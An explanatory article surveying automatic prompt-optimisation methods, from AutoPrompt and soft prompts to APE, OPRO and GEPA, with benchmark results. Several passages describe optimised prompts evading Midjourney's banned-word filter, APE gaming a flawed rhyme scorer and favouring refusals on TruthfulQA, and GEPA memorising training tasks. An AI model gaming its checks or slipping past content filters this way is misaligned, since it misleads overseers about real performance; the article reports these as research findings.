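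However, Melamed and colleagues found that replacing single tokens with a marker for an unknown word usually changed the model's behaviour more for the evil twins than for ordinary prompts. They concluded that even the odd tokens matter. But they tried only one replacement, and that marker may change the model's behaviour even when it replaces a filler token that could be swapped for hundreds of ordinary tokens without effect.

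### Whether the strings work on other models

In the 2023 study, Rakotonirina and colleagues tested AutoPrompt's prompts across 15 models, on a version of LAMA limited to answers in a vocabulary that all the models share. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

| Model tested | Handwritten prompts | Prompts found on BERT | Prompts found on the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (larger version) | 35.8 | 47.0 | 49.5 |
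| RoBERTa (larger version) | 31.6 | 37.8 | 44.1 |
| T5 (large) | 28.2 | 32.3 | 42.0 |
| GPT-2 (smallest) | 7.2 | 4.7 | 11.4 |

The prompts lose accuracy on other models, especially those of a different type, but often still beat handwritten ones. Across all 15 models, BERT's prompts averaged 26.9% and the handwritten ones 22.0%. However, always giving the most common answer for each relation would also score 26.9%, so some of what transfers may be the hints about common answers that AutoPrompt picks up from its training facts.

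Prompts transferred better when the search used two models, one to propose tokens and the other to choose among them. With BERT proposing and T5 choosing, the average rose to 29.5%. The gain depends on which models are paired, since prompts found with T5 and GPT-2 averaged only 16.0%, worse than those found with T5 alone.

Evil twins also transferred to commercial chatbots. Melamed and colleagues gave 100 strings found on Vicuna to other models and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 3. Vicuna got the top grade on 71 strings, Gemini Pro on 75, GPT-4 on 62 and Claude 3 Haiku on 36. These grades do not show whether the odd tokens add anything, since a capable chatbot could probably work out the task from readable words like "aerate soil" and "ways" alone.

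Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, made a comparison that helps here. They used two small models to search for garbled versions of short texts from which a model could reconstruct the original. The search began with the text's own words, shuffled and mixed with exclamation marks. They then gave other models a garbled text with a normal question about it, and did the same with the shuffled starting text. One set of texts described invented things, so that models could not answer from memory, and the other consisted of 100 easy arithmetic problems. The shares of correct answers, in per cent, were:

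| Model and task | Normal text | Shuffled words | Garbled text after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, invented facts | 98 | 61 | 88 |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 95 | 25 | 53 |
| Llama-3-70B, invented facts | 97 | 73 | 93 |
| Llama-3-70B, arithmetic | 100 | 38 | 75 |

Neither of these models took part in the search, so it must have added something that works across different models. But most of the effect comes from the words of the original text. When the researchers removed tokens one by one, removing the original ones usually changed the model's internal state the most, and the search did much worse when it couldn't use them. Garbling also lowers accuracy. GPT-4o got nearly half of the easy arithmetic problems wrong when the prompts were garbled.

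### Soft prompts, and the way back to words

A soft prompt, such as OptiPrompt's, consists of learned numbers fed to the model in place of word embeddings, so a program can adjust them in steps small enough for gradients to be reliable. Averaged over the same 15 models, soft prompts scored 43.4% on LAMA, compared with 32.6% for AutoPrompt's prompts.

A soft prompt's numbers generally work only with the model they were made for. Soft prompts made for BERT scored 2.3% on RoBERTa, even though both models use 768 numbers per token. Soft prompts transferred only between a model and a smaller version derived from it.

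In 2023, Rakotonirina and colleagues converted soft prompts for BERT into text by replacing each list of numbers with the word whose embedding was nearest. Accuracy fell from 48.3% to 1.2%. They also found that when the search started from real words, the nearest words at the end were always the ones it had started from. The search had improved the prompts only through small shifts away from those words, which rounding to the nearest word removes.

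Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) reduced this loss in *Hard Prompts Made Easy* by rounding during the search instead of only at the end. At each step, their program, PEZ, rounds a copy of the soft prompt to real words, calculates the gradient for those words, and uses it to update the unrounded original.

The toy vocabulary from the previous section shows why it matters whether each step changes the rounded token or the unrounded one. Suppose a token starts at "film", (0.9, 0.1), and each step lowers its second number by 0.1. A program that rounds the token after every step never leaves "film", because (0.9, 0.0) is still nearest to "film" and gets rounded back to it. PEZ keeps the unrounded token, so the steps add up. After the third step the token is at (0.9, −0.2), which is nearer to "dialogue", (1.0, −0.4), so the word in the prompt changes.

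On the film reviews used to test AutoPrompt, PEZ reached 88.1% accuracy with GPT-2 Large, compared with 93.4% for a soft prompt and 80.8% with no added prompt. Restricting the prompt to real words therefore lowered accuracy by about five points, but it also let the prompts work on another model. Five of them raised the accuracy of Meta's OPT-6.7B from 58.7% to an average of 72.4%. That is a large gain over a weak baseline, and a sensible handwritten instruction might have achieved as much.

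### RLPrompt: similar strings without gradients from the model

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *RLPrompt*, also produced unreadable strings with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out and learns from a score. This suggests that such strings are not just a quirk of gradient searches. A small language model writes a prompt one token at a time. The program tests the finished prompt on the model that has to do the task, turns the result into a reward, and adjusts a small part added to the prompt-writing model so that high-scoring prompts become more likely. The method needs only the task model's outputs, so it could in principle work with models that companies offer only over the internet.

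For classification, the reward for each training example is

reward = λ × [P(correct class) − highest P(any other class)]

where λ has one fixed value for correct answers and another for wrong ones. Deng and colleagues chose this form because a simpler reward, the probability of the correct class, can favour prompts that push the model towards one class whatever the input. AutoPrompt had the same problem with unbalanced data. They also compare each prompt's reward with those of other prompts on the same input, so that a prompt gets no credit for an easy example.

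With 16 training examples per class and five-token prompts, RLPrompt beat handwritten prompts and AutoPrompt on all the main classification datasets. Its prompts were often ungrammatical gibberish, yet they kept much of their effect on other models. Unlike AutoPrompt, RLPrompt doesn't use gradients from the model being prompted, so those gradients don't explain why the prompts are unreadable. Both methods select prompts only for accuracy, and there are far more ungrammatical strings than grammatical ones, so the best one found is unlikely to be a sentence.

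### A separate way of processing, or noisy keywords

Deng and colleagues took their results as a sign that prompting may not follow human language patterns. The most direct evidence for this view comes from *Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023). It compared which internal units became active in two of Meta's OPT models when they answered LAMA questions with handwritten prompts, AutoPrompt's prompts and soft prompts. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap was 33 to 66 between prompts of the same kind, but only 13 to 26 between different kinds. The units typical of handwritten prompts responded mostly to ordinary words, while many of those typical of machine-made prompts responded to computer code, symbols or fragments. Kervadec and colleagues suggested that the models had accidentally developed a separate pathway for unnatural input.

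This shows that the models process the two kinds of prompt differently, but not that the difference produces the right answers. Kervadec and colleagues say they do not know how units that respond to punctuation would help a model name a continent. Strings full of odd symbols would activate units for odd symbols even if only a few ordinary words in them led the model to the right answer. Their own example fits that explanation, since the prompt "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" did better than sensible wording on the continent relation and contains the most common answer. The overlap was also somewhat higher in the larger of the two models.

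The evidence from deleting and replacing tokens is stronger because it measures effects on the output, and it favours the view that the strings are noisy keywords in which only a few parts affect the result. *Evil twins are not that evil*, which shares all three of the 2023 paper's authors, concludes that the strings exploit the way models handle text in general. Calling them keywords is still too simple, since order matters and Duan and colleagues' searches did much better than shuffled words. An important difference from human readers is that models can give the same fluent answer to a clear sentence and to a garbled version of it, so a good answer doesn't prove that the prompt was clear.

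### Checking and editing an unreadable prompt

People can partly make sense of these strings after the fact. In 2024, Rakotonirina and three co-authors marked the tokens that looked important to them, and those tokens had a median of 2 possible substitutes, compared with 15 for the rest. But these researchers are specialists who could see the model's output as they worked. Someone who has only the string can't easily tell what it will do on a new input. For example, it would be hard to tell from reading one of AutoPrompt's prompts that it made BERT answer "bishop" for everyone.

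Editing an unreadable prompt is harder still. A developer who wants to add a "mixed" class to "Is this review positive or negative?" can type two more words. "Atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" has no obvious place for them, and changing the last token could ruin the prompt. The developer would have to collect examples of mixed reviews and run the search again, and might have to repeat this whenever the model changes. Prasad, Gerschwitz and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Prompt Segmentation and Annotation Optimisation* that when a prompt optimiser's result drifts away from the original wording, users can no longer improve it with what they know about the subject. Their method leaves the user's sentences unchanged and searches only for labels to attach to them, such as "very important".

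Unreadable prompts can also get past simple safeguards. The image generator Midjourney had banned prompts containing "Afghan" because of a copyright dispute over a famous photograph. Wen and colleagues used PEZ to find a prompt without that word that reproduced the picture, and showed that banning more words would not help. Software can spot many such strings by how improbable they are, although this doesn't reveal what a string is for. In the larger model that Kervadec and colleagues tested, AutoPrompt's prompts were about 75 times as surprising as handwritten ones by a standard measure.

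## APE and OPRO: language models that write prompts

AutoPrompt needs the model's gradients, which a program can calculate only if it can run the whole model itself. Anyone can download BERT and RoBERTa, but by 2022 the strongest models couldn't be downloaded. OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers and sold access through an API, an interface that lets other programs send text to a model and get text back. Sun, Shao and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service* that users of such a service usually can't get gradients. They improved soft prompts by repeated trials instead, but a soft prompt consists of numbers, and GPT-3's API accepted only text.

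RLPrompt needs no gradients, but its reward depends on the probability of each class, and many APIs did not return those either. ChatGPT and GPT-4 returned none when Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) wrote *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*. According to *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025), companies that do return probabilities typically give them only for the five most likely tokens. A search that works with any commercial model therefore has to send a prompt and check whether the answer is right. Gradient searches still work on models that people can download, but they take more compute as models grow.

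An early program of this kind was GrIPS, by Prasad, Hase and colleagues (2022). It splits an instruction written for people into phrases and makes random edits: deleting a phrase, swapping two, paraphrasing one, or putting back one it deleted earlier. It tests each edited version on 100 examples and keeps the best. On eight classification tasks, GrIPS raised the average accuracy of the larger of two InstructGPT models from 57.3% to 59.4%, while rewriting the instructions by hand according to published guidelines raised it to 57.9%. These scores are low, since always giving the more common answer would have scored 59.8% in the main test. GrIPS also makes its edits without any information about what the task is.

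### APE: guessing the instruction from examples

Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, had a language model write whole instructions. Their program, Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), gives the model a text saying that someone gave a friend an instruction and five inputs, and the friend wrote an output for each. The text then lists the five pairs and ends with "The instruction was", which a model trained to continue text will complete with a plausible instruction. APE repeats the request to get different candidates, 50 by default.

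APE then puts each candidate in front of other inputs, runs the model that will do the task, and counts the correct outputs. To save money, it can test all the candidates on a few examples, then test only the better candidates on more. Zhou and colleagues also tried scoring candidates by the probability of the right answer, but the count of correct outputs predicted accuracy on new examples better.

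Finally, APE can ask the model to reword the best candidates without changing their meaning, and then score the new versions too. This improved the candidates on average but seldom improved on the best one, so Zhou and colleagues left it out of the standard version.

Suppose the task is to turn a singular noun into its plural. The model sees pairs such as "cat" and "cats" and proposes three instructions, which the program tests on five other words. The outputs here are invented:

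| Candidate instruction | tree | box | city | child | sheep | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an s to the word | trees | boxs | citys | childs | sheeps | 1 of 5 |
| Make the word mean two of them | two trees | two boxes | two cities | two children | two sheep | 0 of 5 |
| Make the word plural | trees | boxes | cities | children | sheeps | 4 of 5 |

The first candidate fits "cat" and "cats" but describes the wrong rule. The second leads to sensible answers that all count as wrong, because the program accepts only an exact match. The program keeps the third and requests variations on it. One of these, "Write the plural form of the noun", might get all five test words right and win. But the two best candidates would differ on only one word, "sheep", so a careful developer would test both on many more.

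In the real experiment, APE chose "pluralize the word", which gave the correct answer for every test word. The search added little here, because every instruction that the largest InstructGPT model proposed worked reasonably well. On a harder task, picking out the words in a sentence that start with a given letter, half of the proposals were off topic.

### APE against human instructions

Zhou and colleagues tested APE with InstructGPT on 24 small language tasks assembled by Or Honovich and colleagues, each with instructions written by people. APE's instructions did at least as well as the human-written instructions on all 24 tasks. Averaged over the middle half of the results, APE's scored 0.810 and the human ones 0.749. On 21 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, APE beat the standard human prompt on 13, tied on four and lost on four. Its largest gain was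 on counting objects, where the score rose from 2 to 44 (100 is expert performance).

The comparison has the same weakness as AutoPrompt's. People had checked that the human instructions were correct, but they hadn't tried 50 wordings on InstructGPT and kept the best. "Human-level" in the title therefore means the level of a person who describes the task correctly but doesn't test the description.

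One of the 24 successes depended on a flaw in the scoring. For the task of finding a rhyme, APE chose an instruction to write a function that capitalises the first letter of a word. InstructGPT returned the same word with a capital, and the scoring program accepted it because it counted a word as rhyming with itself. This instruction scored 100%, while one that asked for a rhyme scored 55%. When the researchers added examples of real rhymes to the prompt, the score of one capitalising instruction fell to 3%.

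Something similar happened on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. When APE searched for truthful answers, it found instructions that told the model to decline many questions. With one, 95% of the answers counted as true, but only 22% were informative. When APE searched for answers that were both true and informative, it found instructions that scored over 40% on the combined measure, compared with 30% for a human-written prompt. Because the instructions are readable, a developer who sees one about capital letters can tell at once that something has gone wrong.

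APE's instructions still transferred poorly between models. Those found with InstructGPT did much worse on the original GPT-3, and those found with GPT-3 did much worse on InstructGPT.

### ProTeGi: criticism in place of a gradient

APE's variations on a good prompt aren't aimed at fixing its errors, because the model that writes them isn't given the examples that went wrong. Pryzant and colleagues at Microsoft wrote a program, ProTeGi, that supplies this information. It starts from a person's first draft, runs it on 64 examples and collects the errors. It then gives a language model four errors at a time and requests reasons why the prompt could have failed on them. In a second request, it gives the model the prompt, the errors and one of these reasons, with an instruction to write an improved prompt. The model also paraphrases the improved prompts to produce more candidates.

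Pryzant and colleagues call the criticism a "gradient" because it is supposed to point out what makes the prompt worse, so that the edit can go the other way. The resemblance is loose, because a written criticism is a guess that may be wrong, while a real gradient is calculated and is correct for small enough changes.

Their own examples show this. One draft prompt was "Is the following text hate speech?" The model answered yes for a comment that bitterly asked whether a New Zealand prison sentence might be short because Muslim lives don't matter, but the human label was no. The criticism was that the prompt assumes hate speech is explicit, whereas this comment was sarcastic and indirect. The revised prompt asked whether the text targets people for their religion, gender or other characteristics. That is more precise, but it has little to do with the criticism, and Pryzant and colleagues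 think the model used its own knowledge of what hate speech is.

Another draft was meant to detect jailbreaks, which are attempts to get an AI system to break its rules. It missed a request for a list of child grooming techniques, supposedly for a school project. The revised prompt asked whether a message was about child grooming instead of whether it was a jailbreak.

Since many edits are bad, ProTeGi depends on testing them. It uses beam search, which means that it carries the four best prompts into the next round instead of only one. To find those four cheaply, it keeps choosing the prompt with the highest value of

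average score so far + c × √(log t / n)

where n is the number of tests that prompt has had, t is the number of selection steps so far, and c is a constant. The second term is large for a prompt with few tests, so a prompt that was unlucky at first gets another chance, while the program soon stops spending money on prompts that keep failing. On jailbreaks, this gave a score of 0.85 (out of 1), compared with 0.77 when the program divided the same number of tests equally.

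Across four tasks, ProTeGi improved on the engineers' first drafts by 15.3% on average, and on an APE-style search by 3.9%. The engineers wrote each draft in one quick pass, so the 15.3% gain is weak evidence of what a person could achieve with more time. That comparison also used the best test result among ProTeGi's final prompts, while the draft had only one try. In a repeat with 12 runs and fewer tests per prompt, ProTeGi was 5 points more accurate than the APE-style search on jailbreaks and 1 or 2 points more accurate on the other tasks. Results peaked after about three rounds, after which the prompts began to fit the particular examples used in the search.

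### OPRO: learning from a list of scores

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, describes a method called OPRO. It shows a model the 20 best prompts so far, sorted from lowest score to highest, with their scores and three examples of the task. It then asks for a new prompt that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible. Each step produces eight new prompts. The same model or a different one tries them out, and their scores go into the list for the next step. The model that writes the prompts gets no criticism of earlier ones, so it has to work out from the list what the better prompts have in common.

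The main tests of OPRO used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. The search scored candidate prompts on about 260 problems, and the final test used 1,319 others. PaLM 2-L, a large Google model without instruction training, answered the problems. The search began with "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.5% on the search problems. The fourth step produced "Let's break it down!" with 71.3%, and the sixth "Let's do the math!" with 78.2%. "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" came at step 107, with 80.2%.

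The growing list of scores mattered, because when the researchers asked for 50 prompts at once without it, none beat the starting phrase. Further rounds had added little to APE, probably because its tasks were easy to describe and the first proposals were already good. Nothing in a maths problem indicates that "Let's do the math!" will work better than "Let's solve the problem", so a program can only find this out by testing.

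With PaLM 2-L, OPRO's prompts also beat "Let's think step by step" by more than 5 points on 19 of 23 harder BIG-Bench tasks. But that phrase contains no information about the task, while many of OPRO's describe it. For a task about humorous misspellings of names, OPRO found "Which is the funniest pun on the artist or movie name?", which a person could easily have written after seeing a few examples.

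*EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a related method, evolutionary search. It starts with a population of prompts, some of them written by people. A language model combines two prompts into a new one and changes some of the wording, and the program keeps the prompts that score best. With Alpaca, a small open model, the better of EvoPrompt's two versions averaged 77.1% on seven classification tasks, compared with 73.8% for APE and 71.1% for handwritten instructions. More than half of the gain over handwritten instructions came from one task, telling subjective sentences from objective ones, where the handwritten instruction did no better than guessing. On film reviews, the handwritten instruction already scored 93.7%, and the search added about one percentage point.

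### "Take a deep breath"

"Let's think step by step" comes from a 2022 paper by Takeshi Kojima and colleagues, who found that it leads models to write out their reasoning and get more maths problems right. Zhou and colleagues used APE to look for a better phrase and found a longer one, which begins "Let's work this out in a step by step way" and adds that the purpose is to make sure of the answer. Yang and colleagues later tested both phrases on two Google models, PaLM 2-L and text-bison, which had instruction training. The shares of GSM8K problems solved, in per cent, were:

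| Added phrase | text-davinci-002 (InstructGPT) | PaLM 2-L | text-bison |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4 | 34.0 | 56.8 |
| Let's think step by step. | 40.7 | 71.8 | 64.4 |
| APE's variant | 43.0 | 58.8 | 65.6 |
| Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step. | not tested | 80.2 | not tested |

PaLM 2-L solved about 110 more of the 1,319 problems with "Take a deep breath" than with "Let's think step by step", a difference far larger than chance would explain. The phrase also did about 9 points better on two other sets of maths problems.

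"Break this down." scored 79.9% on the same model, a difference of four problems from the prompt that mentions breathing, so the mention of breathing may not have helped. The words "step by step" don't explain the high score either, since "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step" scored only 49.4%. A person who tried to derive a rule from these phrases would probably get it wrong.

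The ranking also changes with the model. APE's variant beat Kojima's original phrase by 2.3 points on the model it was made for and by 1.2 on text-bison, but lost by 13 on PaLM 2-L. The best phrase OPRO found for text-bison, "Let's work through this problem step-by-step:", scored 68.5%, only about 4 points above Kojima's, because the model's instruction training had left less to gain from the right phrase.

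With PaLM 2-L, the phrase also came after the question, at the beginning of the answer, whereas a chatbot user normally writes only the question. The model was continuing an answer that already opened with those words, rather than following an instruction to take a deep breath. A solution that opens this way is probably more likely to go on to show its working. Today's reasoning models also write out intermediate steps without being asked, so a user who adds the phrase is requesting something they already do.

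Newer models can still be sensitive to small changes in wording. *promptolution* (Zehle, Heiß and colleagues, 2025) gives two prompts with similar meanings that scored 37.6% and 53.8% on GSM8K with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. The lower-scoring prompt told the model to break the problem into logical steps. But both prompts asked for the answer between two markers, and the scoring program reads only the text between them, so part of the gap may come from misplaced markers.

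### What came after 2023

OPRO needs a capable model to write the prompts. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) reports that smaller models struggle to use a long list of earlier attempts. In *Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Search for Discrete Prompt Optimisation* (2025), OPRO's prompt for detecting hate speech made a 9-billion-parameter model give answers that the scoring program could not accept. With a 32-billion-parameter model, OPRO improved results on three of the four tasks but worsened them on the fourth. Even with a capable model, OPRO can be slow because its new prompts tend to stay close in meaning to the old ones, as *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) found in one example.

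The early programs now serve mainly as baselines and as parts of newer ones. Pan, Kan and colleagues at Meta (2026) combined two of them in *Bi-Level Prompt Optimization for Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* to get a model to rate images as people would. They revised the rating prompt by showing a model the errors that prompt produced, as in ProTeGi. Models do poorly with many images at once, so they used a second prompt to turn each image into a description, and improved that prompt with a list of past attempts and scores, as in OPRO.

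Zehle and colleagues' software library includes OPRO, EvoPrompt and their own CAPO, which chooses the prompt's examples as well as its instruction and outperforms the other two. They consider DSPy the most popular framework for optimising prompts. DSPy includes newer optimisers such as MIPROv2 and GEPA, which revises prompts based on descriptions of their failures.

Some developers have replaced the fixed loop with an agent, a model that chooses which tool to use next. *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) describes one that can read a chain of prompts, work out what each must pass to the next, and edit them one at a time. It is instructed to save every prompt before changing it, make small edits, and never alter the test data. It is also instructed not to copy test questions or answers into a prompt, because that would raise the score without improving the prompt for new questions.

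## GEPA: revising prompts from descriptions of their failures

APE and OPRO each improve a single prompt, but many products chain several together. A system that answers questions from Wikipedia might have one prompt for writing a search query, another for summarising the articles it finds, and a third for writing the answer. The developer may know the right answers to some questions, but usually has no correct queries or summaries for checking the earlier steps. If the final answer is wrong, the score doesn't show which prompt caused the error. GEPA, a prompt optimiser from 2025, gives a language model a record of what the system did at each step and a written account of what went wrong. The model then rewrites one of the prompts.

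### Declaring the steps instead of writing the prompts

GEPA runs within DSPy, a framework for building such systems. In *DSPy*, Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues (2023) liken writing prompts by trial and error to setting a classifier's internal numbers by hand. With DSPy, the developer names only each step's inputs and outputs, for example "question -> answer" or "english_document -> french_translation", and the software turns these names into a basic prompt. The developer connects the steps with ordinary program code and supplies a metric and some training examples, which an optimiser uses to improve the prompts.

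DSPy's first optimisers mainly added worked examples to prompts. They ran the system on training questions and, whenever the final answer was correct, saved each step's input and output as an example for that step. The developer therefore had to supply only the correct final answers. On school maths problems, Khattab and colleagues raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 33% to 82%, though part of the gain came from changing the program, for instance by adding a reasoning step.

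MIPROv2 was the standard optimiser before GEPA. It builds on a method from *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan et al., 2024). MIPROv2 collects sets of worked examples as before, and a language model proposes instructions for each step from a summary of the data and of the system's code. With 18 instructions and 18 sets of examples per step, a two-step system has 104,976 possible combinations. MIPROv2 tests some of them on small batches, fits a statistical model that predicts which others will score well, and tries those next. Its weakness is that the language model writes all the instructions before the search begins, so MIPROv2 can use the test results only to choose between instructions, not to improve them.

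### One round of GEPA

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, start with a system whose prompts are very simple. They divide the available examples into a training set, from which GEPA collects feedback, and a selection set, on which it compares prompts. They count the cost in rollouts, where one rollout is one run of the system on one example, followed by scoring. Each round has five steps:

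1. GEPA picks a version of the system from its pool, which at first contains only the original, and picks one of that version's prompts to revise, taking the prompts in turn.
2. It runs this version on three training examples and saves the traces, which are the inputs, reasoning and outputs of each step. The scoring program adds feedback in words. For a question about Wikipedia, this is a list of the relevant articles that the system has not yet found.
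3. A language model receives the current prompt, the traces and the feedback, and writes a new prompt.
4. GEPA runs the revised system on the same three examples. If the score has not gone up, it discards the revision.
5. If the score has gone up, GEPA adds the revised system to the pool and runs it on every example in the selection set.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the version with the highest average on the selection set.

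ProTeGi based its criticisms only on the inputs and the wrong answers, whereas GEPA can pass on any text the scoring process produces. For example, a program that fails to compile gets a score of zero, but the compiler's error message gives the reason. GEPA also prompts the rewriting model to include any specialised facts about the task that appear in the feedback, because the system may not have access to them later.

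Three examples are very few for judging whether a revision helps. If the original and the revision each have an independent 50% chance of getting any answer right, the revision will still score higher on three examples about one time in three. The selection set corrects such mistakes, but with 300 selection examples, checking one revision takes 300 rollouts, compared with six for the small batch. These checks use most of GEPA's rollouts. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) tested variants that made 20 full checks instead of 30 and revised more prompts between checks. One or another of the variants came first in seven of ten combinations of model and dataset.

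### Choosing which version to revise

An obvious way to run the search is to always revise the version with the highest average. Suppose the pool contains four versions with these scores on three selection examples:

| Version | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.9** | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.47 |
| B | 0.5 | **0.6** | 0.5 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.3 | **0.8** | 0.50 |
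| D | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.43 |

A greedy search would pick B to revise every time, even though A's prompt probably contains something useful for example 1 that B's lacks, and C's probably does for example 3. GEPA instead finds the best version on each example separately. A, B and C each lead on one example, so GEPA picks each of them with a probability of one third. D leads on none, so GEPA never picks it, although its average is close to A's. If there were a fourth example and A led on that too, A's chance would rise to one half. If the search stopped here, GEPA would still return B, because the final choice depends on the average.

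The "Pareto" in GEPA's full name, Genetic-Pareto, refers to this rule. Economists call an option Pareto-optimal if no other option is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. D is not Pareto-optimal because B beats it on all three examples.

Agrawal and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which prompt to revise, using the same small model on four benchmarks. Always revising the best prompt raised the average score by 6.1 points over the original prompts. Keeping the best four, as ProTeGi does, raised it by 5.1 points, and GEPA's rule raised it by 12.4. In one search, the method that always revised the best prompt found an improvement on its first try, then used the rest of its budget trying to improve on that prompt.

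GEPA can also merge two versions of the same system that have improvements to different prompts. Merging raised the average score by about one point with one of the two models tested and lowered it by more than two points with the other.

### From one line to a page of rules

In the system for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the original prompt for the second search was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." It doesn't mention that the system has already run one search using the original question. GEPA's final version, about a page long, explains the earlier search and instructs the model to look for articles which that search missed, instead of paraphrasing the question. In the prompt's example, the summary contains the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the query should name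 the region, as in "Madeira archipelago population in 2011".

Accuracy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini rose from 38% to 69%. However, anyone who had built the system could have written most of these rules, since they describe how it works. The gain therefore reflects how much the one-line prompt left out as well as how good GEPA is. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) applied GEPA to a prompt that people had already refined, for a model that checks another model's use of software tools. GEPA improved the results by only 1.5 and 2.8 points on two tests, while the prompt grew from 358 to 1,599 tokens.

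The extra length can also bring little benefit. In PUPA, a privacy benchmark, the system must rewrite a user's request to remove personal information before sending it to an outside model. The one-line prompt scored 82.3 on the selection set. The first revision in the winning lineage added an instruction to leave out or generalise names, dates and places, and scored 91.0. Two more revisions added more rules, such as a ban on course codes, and raised the score to 94.7.

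A developer can read and edit these prompts, which was nearly impossible with AutoPrompt's strings. Reading them may also show that the optimiser has memorised its training examples. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA revised the prompt of an agent that carries out tasks on a computer's command line. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195. Much of the new text consisted of lessons named after individual training tasks. They included exact file paths and error messages, and would be of little use on a different task.

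### Results on six benchmarks

Agrawal and colleagues used two models, GPT-4.1 Mini and Qwen3 8B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Besides HotpotQA and PUPA, they tested:

- HoVer, where the system has to find every article needed to check a claim
- IFBench, which tests obedience to precise instructions such as using a word at least three times
- AIME 2025, 30 problems from an American mathematics competition
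- LiveBench-Math, a broader set of maths questions

These are the scores on held-out examples:

| Benchmark | Qwen3: original | Qwen3: reinforcement learning | Qwen3: MIPROv2 | Qwen3: GEPA | GPT-4.1 Mini: original | GPT-4.1 Mini: MIPROv2 | GPT-4.1 Mini: GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 38.0 | 58.0 | 69.0 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 46.3 | 48.3 | 51.7 |
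| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 78.6 | 83.4 | 94.5 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 47.8 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 59.3 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 58.2 | 61.8 | 64.1 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 53.0 | 58.7 | 65.2 |

GRPO, the reinforcement learning method compared with GEPA, changes the model's weights and leaves the prompts alone. It has the model answer the same question several times and makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. It used 24,000 rollouts on each benchmark. GEPA's average score was 6 points higher, but more than half of that lead comes from HotpotQA, and GRPO scored 6 points higher on AIME.

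The paper's summary reports that GEPA used up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO. That figure comes from IFBench and counts only the 678 rollouts GEPA took to find its best prompt. On this benchmark, GEPA improved on the original prompt by less than 2 points, while GRPO made the model slightly worse. GEPA's full searches took between 1,839 and 7,051 rollouts, 3 to 13 times fewer than GRPO.

The two methods also had different information. GRPO received only scores, whereas GEPA received written feedback that could name the articles the system had failed to find. Agrawal and colleagues set out to demonstrate this advantage, but it depends on the developer being able to provide such feedback. They also note that researchers often use far more rollouts for reinforcement learning, up to hundreds of thousands, so GRPO might have caught up with a larger budget. The results are good evidence for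 choosing GEPA when only a limited number of rollouts is practical and the reasons for failure are easy to put into words.

GEPA's lead over MIPROv2 averages about 7 points with either model. The "over 10%" in the paper's summary applies only to some individual benchmarks. GEPA won with instructions alone, although Opsahl-Ong and colleagues had found in 2024 that worked examples were often essential for the largest gains. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the change mainly to newer models, which are better at following instructions and reviewing their own output. Written feedback can't explain all of GEPA's success, since two other optimisers that received it, TextGrad and Trace, averaged 59.1 and 56.3 with GPT-4.1 Mini.

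GEPA's prompts also work on models other than the one used to find them. Prompts found with Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points, compared with 12 for prompts found on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. APE's instructions, by contrast, transferred poorly between versions of GPT-3. GEPA's prompts probably transfer better because they mostly explain the task, which helps any model that can follow the explanation.

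### One agent instead of a pool

The 2026 paper *Simplicity is Enough* tests whether GEPA needs its pool. Its agent, ReAPO, edits chains of prompts by repeatedly revising a single version. In each round, it runs the system on every training example and reads the traces of up to 15 of the worst results. It compares these with correct solutions where it has them and looks for recurring errors. It then revises the prompts that seem responsible and usually goes back to the previous version if the score falls. After five or six rounds, it returns the version with the best training score, without using a selection set.

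When GPT-4.1 Mini both ran the system and wrote the revisions, ReAPO did about as well as GEPA on five of the six benchmarks and slightly worse on PUPA, where it scored 91.4 and GEPA 93.0. When GPT-5 wrote the revisions, ReAPO scored clearly higher than GEPA on HoVer, AIME and PUPA. It used 2.5 to 7.8 times fewer rollouts than GEPA, depending on the benchmark. With GPT-4.1 Mini, ReAPO's six searches cost $17.40 in total, compared with $64.50 for GEPA's.

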